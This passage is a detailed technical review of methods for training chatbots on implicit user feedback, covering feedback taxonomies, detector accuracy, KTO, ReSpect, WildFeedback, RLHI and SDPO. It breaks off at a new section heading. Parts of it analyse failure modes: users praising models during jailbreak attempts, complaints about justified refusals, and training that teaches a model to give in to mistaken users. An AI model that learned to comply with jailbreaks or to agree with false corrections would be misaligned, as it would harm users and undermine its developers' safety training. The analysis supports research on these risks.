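Oddly, training on predictions of the workers' choices improved the models more than training on the choices themselves. Chang and colleagues explain that the predictions came with confidence levels, which their version of DPO could use, while the stated choices did not. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the label source from that of the training method. The most accurate predictions also didn't produce the largest improvement, so the benefit can't come from accuracy alone.

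A small paid sample like this can show that reading behavior contains some information about preference, because the researchers also asked the workers which answer they preferred. A company that logs only mouse movements has nothing to check its interpretation against. The sample can't show how well the method would work in ordinary use. These workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and knew they would have to rate every answer, and 27 of them completed 80% of the tasks. Chatbot users usually see one response, and they may spend a long time on it because they are enjoying it, struggling to understand it or checking it for mistakes.

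## Finding feedback in follow-up messages

In a typed reply, a user can explain what was wrong with a response, which they can't do with a click or a mouse movement. But many replies in a chat log are just the next request, so a developer has to find the ones that contain feedback and decide whether each is positive or negative. Logs are too large for people to read, so developers usually use a language model for this, with a definition of feedback in its prompt.

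### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort feedback into one positive class and four negative ones. They count only what the text makes explicit, such as thanks, a complaint or a repeated request, and ignore users who silently move on. One author read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback.

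The replies in this table are invented. The user has asked for a message telling a tenant that a plumber will come on Thursday.

| Class | Polarity | Example | Cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | Positive | "Perfect, thank you" | 9 |
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | Negative | "Write a text to my tenant about Thursday's plumber visit" | 37 |
| Saying the response is wrong, with a correction | Negative | "No, he's coming on Thursday, not Tuesday" | 18 |
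| Saying the response is wrong, without a correction | Negative | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for missing information | Negative | "Shouldn't it say what time?" | 24 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues place the last class between praise and complaint, because a user who asks for one more detail probably found the response mostly right. They expect such requests to become more common as models improve. A developer who labels feedback only as positive or negative would then mark more and more good but incomplete responses as bad.

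A second annotator also labeled 68 of the conversations. The two agreed on what counted as feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both saw feedback, they chose the same class 79% of the time.

### One message, opposite labels

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts follow-up messages by their role in grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. A message can address a misunderstanding ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), try to prevent one by asking what the other party meant, or advance the conversation by building on what came before.

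Shaikh and colleagues found that 18% of user messages in logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat corrected a misunderstanding and 5% restated a request. In a third dataset, where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%, although the tasks also differed. They also found that, among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or restating an instruction from the previous half hour. A detector that processes one conversation at a time will miss these corrections and restatements.

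The two schemes differ on onward questions, which build on a response. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a user who receives a story and asks, "Can you make it longer?" They count this as advancing the conversation because it implies that the user understood the story. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would probably call it negative, since the user wanted something the response lacked. Liu and colleagues write that onward questions aren't feedback, but their example of negative feedback is a similar request, in which a user asks for a label on the y-axis of a plot.

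Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) sort follow-up messages into only two classes in *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, a technical disclosure (a public description of an invention). They count an attempt to fix a response as negative and a question that moves on from it as positive, because moving on suggests that the user's goal was met. They propose using these labels in reinforcement learning to make responses that lead to refinements less likely.

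Counting relevant follow-up questions as positive feedback changes the data a great deal. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labeled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. To get more positive examples, they added a class for relevant questions that show engagement. They also relabeled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because each closely resembled a nearby message with positive feedback. By their figures, about 30% of the resulting 186,000 examples are positive. Most of the positive examples must come from users who continued with the topic, since so few users state their approval.

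A follow-up question that builds on a response shows that the user accepted the response enough to continue from it. Such a question is poor evidence that the response was correct, though, because a user who believes a false answer will ask the same kind of question.

### How often users give feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues released labels only for messages with feedback. Liu and colleagues labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and found feedback in more than half of user messages at later turns. Two of them independently labeled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for positive, negative or none, and 0.60 for the full set of six labels (the five classes and "no feedback").

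Liu and colleagues found feedback even more often, in 271 of 327 messages (83%). The LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations inflate this figure, because Liu and colleagues reused the ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. But Liu and colleagues chose the 34 WildChat conversations at random, and found feedback in 165 of those 179 messages (92%).

Peng and colleagues found feedback in only 18% of follow-up messages from the same source. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to identify feedback and found it in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations, or about 6% of messages. A sample of 34 conversations is small, and nearly half of its messages come from the fifth turn or later, when a user may be repeatedly adjusting the same text, but this can't explain such a large gap. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in definition, since Liu and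 colleagues count every restated request and every request for something missing.

The ratio of negative to positive feedback also depends on how researchers define feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 15 negative examples for each positive one, while Shi and colleagues found between three and four. Shi and colleagues counted humor and sharing personal details as signs of satisfaction, as well as thanks and praise.

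### How accurate the detectors are

A detector's precision is the share of the messages it flags that contain feedback, and its recall is the share of all feedback that it flags. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open-weight model, as their detector. It flagged 134 passages in their hand-labeled conversations, and 58 of these matched the human labels, for a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. It never mislabeled praise as complaint or the reverse, and the researchers considered many of its false alarms debatable. In one, a user asked a chatbot how it worked and then, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector classified this as a request for missing information, while the annotator considered it a new question.

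The researchers then ran the detector on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted 173,859 examples. If the detector's precision stayed the same, a human annotator would reject about 99,000 of them.

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with examples and gave it to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. On the fully labeled conversations, the model had 61% precision and 36% recall, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback. By their counts, a rule that flagged every message after the first would have had 83% precision.

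The exact scores are hard to trust. The detector was 42% accurate at telling feedback from no feedback but 49% accurate at choosing among all six labels. These figures can't both be right if they come from the same predictions, because any prediction that gets the label right also gets right whether there was feedback.

Other models seem to do better, at least on clear cases:

- GPT-4o's labels in the study by Shi and colleagues agreed with human annotators' at a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.
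- Peng and colleagues checked 200 of gpt-oss-120b's labels by hand and found most of the positive and negative ones correct. The neutral messages were all new requests or onward questions, so it had missed few open complaints.
- In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), a language model and two people labeled students' replies to an AI tutor. Agreement between the model and each person was 0.87 to 0.95 for signs of confusion and understanding. It was lower for whether a reply continued the topic or started a new one.

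None of these tests repeats the one by Liu and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Some recent studies also don't measure recall. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of users who question a chatbot's answers, checked about 20 flagged examples for each of its word-list detectors. This gives a rough estimate of precision but can't show which messages the detectors missed.

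Messages that make sense only in light of earlier turns are still difficult to classify. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, asked 16 models whether a new message fit the user's earlier requirements, openly revised them, or conflicted with them without saying so. An unstated conflict might be a request for a late-night jazz show from someone planning a trip with their children. On F1, which combines precision and recall, Kimi K2.6 averaged 66 out of 100 across the three classes, Claude Opus 4.8 62 and GPT-5.5 44. On average, the models recognized only a quarter of the unstated conflicts and usually took the rest for ordinary messages. Finding feedback is a different task, but it takes a similar skill to recognize that a polite new request repeats one the assistant ignored.

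People also find some of these distinctions hard. In the study by Shaikh and colleagues, much of the early disagreement among annotators was over whether a user was asking for clarification or asking a question that moved the conversation forward. The developer has to decide which label such messages should get before a better model can classify them correctly.

### What users praise

A detector that finds praise correctly can still supply bad training data. Liu and colleagues used their detector to sample, from each of the two logs, 1,000 prompts followed by positive feedback, 1,000 followed by negative feedback and 1,000 random ones. An automatic toxicity scorer rated the prompts followed by positive feedback as slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read the conversations, they found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests that it could have refused.

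In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts whose responses users praised were the lowest in quality. Many were jailbreaking attempts, which try to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. Whether or not the praise is sincere, a developer who trains on it rewards the model for complying.

The pattern was reversed in WildChat, where praised prompts had the highest average quality scores, perhaps because users were thanking the model for handling a demanding and well-specified task. Praise from people who bring their own work may therefore be more useful than praise from people testing a model's limits.

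Users also complain when a model is right to refuse. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so refusals explain little of the negative feedback. But even a few complaints about justified refusals can harm a reward model trained on them. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on 572 such complaints. Without this step, the share of test cases in which their reward model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

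### Scoring satisfaction across a conversation

Satisfaction estimation asks how a user felt about a conversation as a whole. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, developed a method called SPUR for Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It learns a rubric, or scoring guide, from conversations in which users clicked "Like" or "Dislike":

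1. GPT-4 reads each conversation along with the user's click and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these lists, one batch at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation without a click, GPT-4 decides whether each sign is present. If so, it rates from 1 to 10 how much the sign affects the user's overall satisfaction. An absent sign gets 0.

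The final score is the sum of the satisfaction ratings minus the sum of the dissatisfaction ratings, so it can range from −100 to 100. If a user complains about one response (dissatisfaction rated 5) and later thanks the assistant for a better one (satisfaction rated 8), the conversation scores 3. Because the total doesn't show which response was bad, Shi and colleagues adapted the rubric to label single messages.

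Lin and colleagues tested whether SPUR could predict clicks it had not seen. After learning from about 400 Bing Copilot conversations, it was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4 with a hand-written prompt. Always guessing the more common label would have been right about 69.5% of the time. Scores for all 20 signs differed between liked and disliked conversations in the expected direction.

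This test covers only people who clicked, and they may express themselves differently from those who didn't. When Microsoft ran simplified detectors for gratitude and complaints on a week of live traffic, users gave more of their praise through clicks and more of their criticism in writing. Clicks also reflect the user's opinion at the time, so if a user clicks "Like" on a wrong answer, SPUR's prediction counts as correct if it matches the click.

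A rubric learned on one product also works less well on another. Learning new rubrics for three sets of task-oriented conversations, such as hotel booking, improved the F1 score by an average of 13% over the Bing Copilot rubric. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) reports lower scores for SPUR on the same three sources when it also has to recognize neutral users.

*BoRP* (2026), a later method, learns a five-point scale of user acceptance. Strong praise scores a 5. Questions that carry the conversation forward, a run of similar tasks, and conversations that recover after a poor start score a 4. As with the engagement labels in *WildReward*, the assistant can score highly even if the user says nothing about its responses.

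A stricter test compares estimates of satisfaction with users' own ratings of each response. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 6,474 responses to 90 people who were planning meals, gifts, trips or courses of study. Estimates from a method modeled on SPUR correlated at only 0.13 with the users' ratings. An LLM judge given a summary of each user's past ratings and requirements reached 0.36.

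The task is harder than the one SPUR was built for, because the evaluator has to predict the rating of a response from the conversation up to that response, without the user's next message. Yet simply reusing the same user's ratings of similar past responses gave a correlation of 0.33, nearly as high as the best method's. Much of the improvement may therefore come from knowing how generously a person rates, since an estimator without past ratings can easily mistake a demanding user for one who received poor responses.

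## Training methods that use follow-up messages

After finding feedback in a follow-up message, a developer has to decide how much of the message to train on. The simplest methods keep only whether the feedback was positive or negative, while others use everything the user wrote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, gives an example in which a user asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. The first word was right and the model should have stopped there, but a negative label alone would not show which part of the answer was wrong.

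Some user replies are poor evidence of how good the previous response was. Two invented exchanges help show how each method handles such replies. In one, a user asks for YES or NO on whether 91 is prime. The model correctly answers "NO", since 91 is 7 × 13, but the user insists that it is prime. In the other, the model correctly answers a yes-or-no question about water with just "YES", and the user then makes a new request: "Explain why."

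### Training on polarity alone

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but a chat log usually has only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only one response, labeled good or bad. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

As in DPO, the method tracks how much more likely a response has become since training began, r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. The quantity to maximize, averaged over the examples, is:

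λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀)) for a good response

λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r)) for a bad response

The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from π_ref. If training makes a good response more likely by making all sorts of responses more likely, z₀ rises too and the training objective improves little.

The weights λ_D and λ_U can offset the shortage of praise in chat logs. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. If there are 15 complaints for every piece of praise, each praised response would count 15 to 22.5 times as much as a criticized one. In one of their tests, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples.

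In the YES or NO example, KTO lowers the probability of the whole response, "YES, water is wet". It penalizes every token equally, including the correct "YES", and the label doesn't show what the model should have written.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied KTO to the feedback they had extracted from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They first trained Mistral-7B to imitate 8,448 praised responses, then used KTO to add criticized ones. They kept only the two of their four negative feedback classes in which the user says the response is wrong, expecting these to be the clearest. GPT-4 preferred the model to the original Mistral in 78% of comparisons after imitation and 79% after KTO, and the KTO step raised the model's scores from two reward models by three and four points. The original was easy to beat because it had not been trained to chat, and a model trained on random responses from the same log won 75%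 of comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that training on whether feedback is positive or negative can make a model worse.

KTO partly protects against false labels because the curve σ flattens at both ends, so an example has almost no effect once r is far from z₀. If a response labeled "bad" has become much more likely during training, the label may well be a mistake, and the example barely changes the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the model can also fail to learn from examples that are hard but necessary.

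This protection is missing at the start of training, when r is zero for every response and the curve is steepest. The complaint from the user who thinks 91 is prime therefore has its full effect until the model has learned otherwise from other examples. Because only two answers are permitted, making "NO" less likely makes "YES" more likely. The follow-up "Explain why" would probably do less harm in this experiment, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded requests for more information from the KTO step.

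### A model that labels its own past actions

A model that is bad at a task may still recognize a complaint about its work. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReSpect, a method based on this idea. It needs no hired annotators and no stronger model.

The test was a game in which a crowdworker and the model saw the same ten tangrams, which are abstract shapes, in different orders. The worker knew which three to five were the targets and described them in words, often over several turns, while the model selected and deselected shapes. The pair won if the model had selected exactly the targets within 20 turns.

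The researchers first trained IDEFICS2-8B, a model that can process images and text, on 25 games between people. After each round of about 330 games, a copy of IDEFICS2-8B without the game training labeled each action positive or negative based on the action and what the worker wrote next, without access to the correct answers. The researchers then retrained the playing model to imitate the positive actions from all rounds so far.

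Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. To check whether the workers had just learned how to talk to the model, Chen and colleagues brought back the initial version during the final round. It won 33% of its games, so the workers' learning can't explain most of the gain.

The researchers also tried to learn from the negative labels. One variant used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a positive label and −0.1 for a negative one, and another used KTO. Both did worse than imitating the positive actions and ignoring the rest. One KTO version deteriorated and began to issue meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". The comparison is a little unfair to KTO, because its model carried over from round to round while the others started afresh each time. But Chen and colleagues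 plausibly attribute the overall pattern to the large number of possible selections, since ruling out one gives the model little information.

In the YES or NO example, ReSpect would correctly label "YES, water is wet" as negative, but its best version would then discard it. The model could learn the right behavior only from cases where it happened to answer "YES" alone and the user was content.

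Discarding complaints limits the damage from mistaken ones. When the user who thinks 91 is prime complains about a correct answer, the model loses a good example but doesn't learn the wrong answer. A wrong answer that the user believes does more harm. The user moves on to the next stage, which the labeling prompt lists as typical positive feedback, so the model learns to imitate the error. This problem doesn't show up in the game, because the workers always know the targets.

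### Rewriting the criticized response

A complaint often contains enough information to write a better response. Shi and colleagues used the messages expressing dissatisfaction that they had found in WildChat to build 20,281 preference pairs. GPT-4o summarized what the user seemed to want, for example short and direct answers, and then answered the original prompt with this summary in its instructions. The researchers labeled the new response as preferred and the one that drew the complaint as rejected.

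For the YES or NO example, the summary might be "answer only YES or NO", and the pair would be "YES" over "YES, water is wet". The pair adds information that KTO lacked by showing where the two responses differ. Both begin with "YES", so that word cancels out in DPO's formula and training acts on what comes after it.

Shi and colleagues also made versions in which the model being trained writes both responses, one with the summary and one without. Small models often failed to follow the summary. Only about half of the responses they wrote with it fit the user's wishes better than the alternative, compared with over 70% of GPT-4o's, so the researchers filtered out the failures.

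To see what the users' feedback contributed, the researchers also trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts from instruction collections for which GPT-4o chose the better response. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a baseline's.

| Training data | Phi 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
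| None | 24.3 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| WildFeedback, GPT-4o's responses | 34.9 | 34.2 | 39.4 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o's responses | 32.5 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| WildFeedback, the model's own responses | 29.0 | 30.1 | 42.6 |
| UltraFeedback, the model's own responses | 27.2 | 28.8 | 38.3 |

Training on WildFeedback improved every model, but training on UltraFeedback, which contains no user feedback, produced most of the same gain. Scores with WildFeedback ranged from 4.3 points higher than with UltraFeedback to 1.2 points lower.

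GPT-4o compared answers from two versions of Llama 3, one trained on WildFeedback and the other on UltraFeedback, to 540 requests like those that had drawn complaints. The WildFeedback version won 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4o was also given a summary of the user's preferences, but this second test partly measures whether the model learned to satisfy the kind of summary used to create its training data.

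### Meta's version, and what its filter removes

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach from Meta called RLHI. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of the user messages in WildChat as requests to try the same task again that included feedback. Llama 3.1 8B uses each of these messages to revise the earlier response. RLHI also condenses each user's past messages into a persona of up to five preferences. The prompt includes this persona during DPO training, so the model learns to connect a rewrite with the sort of person who asked for it.

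To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new responses to go with them. The original responses in these pairs are therefore Llama's, not the ones users complained about. If Llama answered "YES" where ChatGPT wrote "YES, water is wet", the user's complaint would not apply to the new response.

Filtering removes some of these mismatches. A reward model scores both versions, and the researchers discard a rewrite that scores lower than the original. They also discard pairs in which the rejected response falls below a length threshold of 1,878, because they take short responses as a sign of a poor prompt. RLHI would therefore not train on the "YES, water is wet" example, which is much shorter.

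In the main test, OpenAI's o3 compared new responses with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 users. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% after. A model trained on rewrites made without seeing the feedback or the earlier response won 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 points didn't depend on the user's feedback. Without the quality filters, the method gained only 2.5 points. The gain therefore depends heavily on how the reward model scores rewrites, and those scores are based largely on other data.

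Jin and colleagues also tried the method on mathematics. Simulated users pointed out the first faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong solutions but didn't correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users were unusually reliable because their objections came from human annotations of each step.

### When the rewrite obeys the wrong message

When a user is mistaken, a rewriting method can do more harm than KTO because it puts the mistake into the preferred response. If GPT-4o follows the user who thinks 91 is prime, the pair trains the model to prefer "YES" to "NO". Shi and colleagues tell GPT-4o that the response should be safe, which guards against harmful requests but not factual errors. RLHI's filter would catch the error if its reward model penalized the wrong answer.

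The follow-up message "Explain why" is just as much of a problem when the original prompt asked for YES or NO. A rewrite that follows it would contain an explanation, and training would favor that rewrite over a plain "YES". The model would learn to ignore the original instruction.

RLHI's examples of feedback include messages that change the request. One user asked for 20 summer camp themes and then wrote "give me 20 more make them creative". Another asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then how that world's social classes saw the practice. The first answer had not clearly failed in either case. A third user asked for "a 2000 word essay" and later complained, "i said 2000 + word", although the original request did not include the "+". Jin and colleagues suggest that the complaint could still help the assistant interpret this user's word limits in future.

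In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) separate feedback that would improve the answer for everyone from feedback that applies to one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may not want a vegan one. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to all future users with the same question. It classified 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1% of them. By this estimate, more than half of the negative feedback in their data is unsuitable for training a model that serves everyone, although much of it could help the assistant serve the user who gave it.

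### A reward model that sees the user's history

RLHI's second method uses the persona to train on requests that users gave no feedback on. Llama generates 64 responses to each request, with the persona in its prompt. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores each response, also using the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair for DPO.

If the user in the YES or NO example has made similar complaints before, the persona might include "wants one-word answers to yes-or-no questions". When the user later asks whether glass is a liquid, the reward model should score "NO" higher than a paragraph, so the user doesn't have to complain again.

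Adding personas raised the win rate for personalization from 52.7% to 61.0%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no user histories, the two versions scored 77.9 and 77.0, compared with 20.9 for the untrained model. Almost all of that increase must come from the reward model's general judgment of quality.

The personalization score depends on whether the persona describes the user accurately. In the test, o3 summarized the user's history with the same instructions that had produced the training personas, then judged which response fit the summary. If those instructions produce summaries that mistake temporary impatience for a lasting preference for short answers, the error will affect both the training and the test. Ten people also compared responses and preferred the two trained versions of Llama to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases, but they were judging other people's conversations.

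Another risk arises when a user repeatedly objects to correct answers. Their persona might include a preference for an assistant that accepts corrections, and the reward model would then favor agreement on questions the user had never raised.

### Hindsight self-distillation

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, SDPO, uses the whole follow-up message without writing a new response. It relies on a model's ability to do better once it has seen the user's complaint. The researchers add the follow-up message to the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer. The model then calculates how likely each token of its old response would have been with this extra information.

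Let x be the conversation up to the response, o the user's follow-up message, y_i the token at position i, and y_<i the tokens before it. The advantage of each token is:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table applies the formula to "YES, water is wet" with invented probabilities.

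| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Almost the entire penalty falls on the comma, where the response stopped following the instruction. After the comma, the rest of the sentence is predictable with or without the complaint. Making the comma less likely after "YES" makes the model more likely to stop there, which is what the user wanted. KTO would have penalized all five tokens equally.

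The procedure is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities. The teacher is the same model with the follow-up message in its prompt. The researchers hold the teacher fixed during each update and show that, on average, using the advantages as rewards has the same effect as moving the model's probabilities toward the teacher's.

### Does the advantage measure what the user wants?

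Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the advantage to the user's latent reward, meaning the unobserved value of a response to the user. They make two assumptions, which they describe as idealized. Users choose their next message according to the reward it will bring them, r(x, y, o):

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y)

The model also has to take account of the message as a perfect Bayesian would:

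π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × p(o | x, y)

The second assumption makes the ratio π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) equal to p(o | x, y) / p(o | x), and the first makes that equal to exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y). Taking logarithms and averaging over the messages the user might send gives:

average advantage of the whole response = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that SDPO can be seen as implicitly maximizing the user's latent reward. But Z also depends on the response, so a higher advantage means a higher reward only if Z is about the same for the responses being compared. Suppose a response has a reward of 5 whatever the user types next. Then log Z is also 5 and the average advantage is zero, as it would be for a response with a reward of −5. Under these assumptions, the average advantage measures how strongly the response affects what the user says next, which isn't the same as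 how good the response was. The case for SDPO therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### Training on 14,000 conversations

The main experiment used 14,000 WildChat conversations from the subset that Shi and colleagues selected for feedback. These contain about 50,000 responses with a follow-up message. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the hard prompts from ArenaHard-v2 cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

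| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

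The smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but got slightly worse at hard prompts, while the 8B model improved on all five measures. Two versions of another model, Olmo3-7B, gained less than two points on any measure. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so changes of a point or less may be noise. They also chose the learning rate by testing four values on Qwen3-4B, which may have inflated that model's scores.

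The last column shows the results for 14,000 conversations that were not filtered for user feedback. The gains were smaller, and the score on hard prompts fell. SDPO can run without a feedback detector, but it works better when a detector first selects the conversations that contain feedback.

The theory assumes that the model learns from its own responses, not from those in WildChat. Still, the gains didn't come from copying the older models in that log, since training Qwen3-4B to imitate the same responses lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

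SDPO also uses only the next message, although a user may not discover a fault until several turns later. AI agents have the same problem with the feedback they get from software. In an example from *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), an agent makes up a person's details, looks them up and gets back only "user not found", which doesn't show that the details were made up. The paper's method condenses the later interaction into a short note on each turn for the teacher. On three benchmarks, it matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning method while using an eighth as many trial runs. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports only modest improvements from the plain form of hindsight self-distillation on agent tasks, and proposes also training the model to predict the feedback.

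### Adapting to one user

SDPO can also update a model after every exchange with a single user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In one test, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B learned from the replies. The updated model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in more than 95% after 200. It also matched or outperformed the original model when the original had the user's preferences in its prompt. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to them.

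In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played a user with three compatible preferences, such as a dislike of emojis, and introduced a new one every 500 exchanges. Qwen3-8B learned each without forgetting the earlier ones.

The simulated users were instructed to comment only on how well the response fit their profile, so they never changed the subject or made a new request. The same model that played the user also judged the results, with instructions to ignore factual correctness. The tests show that SDPO can pick up a style quickly, but they don't measure whether accuracy suffers.

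### Irrelevant, changed and mistaken messages

Many follow-up messages are unrelated to the previous response. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks, "What is 27*4?" The question doesn't affect how the email should read, so the advantages are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from it. Unrelated messages occasionally produced weakly positive advantages, so SDPO can slightly reward a response just because the user changed the subject.

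A follow-up that changes the request affects the advantages because it is relevant to the response. When a user followed a draft email with a request for a formal, professional rewrite, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got large negative advantages. Kleine Buening and colleagues interpret this as teaching the model to write work emails more formally. That is reasonable if the user had wanted formality all along, but if they had decided to send a second version to someone else, the first draft needed no correction. Similarly, the follow-up "Explain why" could make stopping after "YES" look like a mistake, because the teacher's input includes that later request.

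When the user is mistaken, the outcome depends on how the model responds to being contradicted. If it still assigns "NO" a high probability after the user says 91 is prime, the advantage is near zero and training does no harm. If it switches to the user's answer, "NO" gets a negative advantage and training makes the error last. The note in the prompt makes this switch more likely because it is an instruction to let the user's message guide the answer.

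SDPO also does not distinguish honest users from those trying to steer the model toward unsafe behavior. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the prompt could include principles for interpreting feedback, but they did not test this.

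## Does training on follow-up messages make models better?

Researchers disagree about whether training on follow-up messages makes models better. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used the content of users' complaints to improve answers and train models, and they called the feedback a noisy signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests fail to show it. The dispute mixes three separate questions: whether a complaint helps a model fix the response the user complained about, whether training on such fixes improves answers to other people's requests, and whether automatic judges can recognize a fix.

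### A second answer, with and without the complaint

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from each of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which their detector had found negative feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini, chosen because it was stronger than the models in the logs, answer each request twice. It wrote the "fresh" answer from the request alone and the "informed" answer from the request, the original response and the user's complaint.

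A reward model scored the answers, once with the complaint in its prompt and once without. The table shows how often the first answer in each row outscored the second.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against original response | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Informed answer against original response | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
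| Informed answer against fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| The chatbot's actual next reply against original response | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

GPT-4o-mini's new answers easily beat the original responses even when it wasn't given the user's complaint. Its answers did no better when it was given the complaint, even if the reward model was given it too.

The bottom row helps explain the very low scores in the "hidden" columns. The chatbot wrote its next reply for the user's second message, so the reply looks poor when scored against the first alone. If someone asks for a summary of an article and then says "two sentences, please", a two-sentence summary seems too short for the original request. The 19% and 9% therefore partly reflect information missing from the reward model's input, which makes them weaker evidence than the 48% and 44%.

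The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the complaint, because only the informed answer was generated with the old response in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini may have carried over some of the faults in that response, which came from a weaker model.

### Training on the new answers

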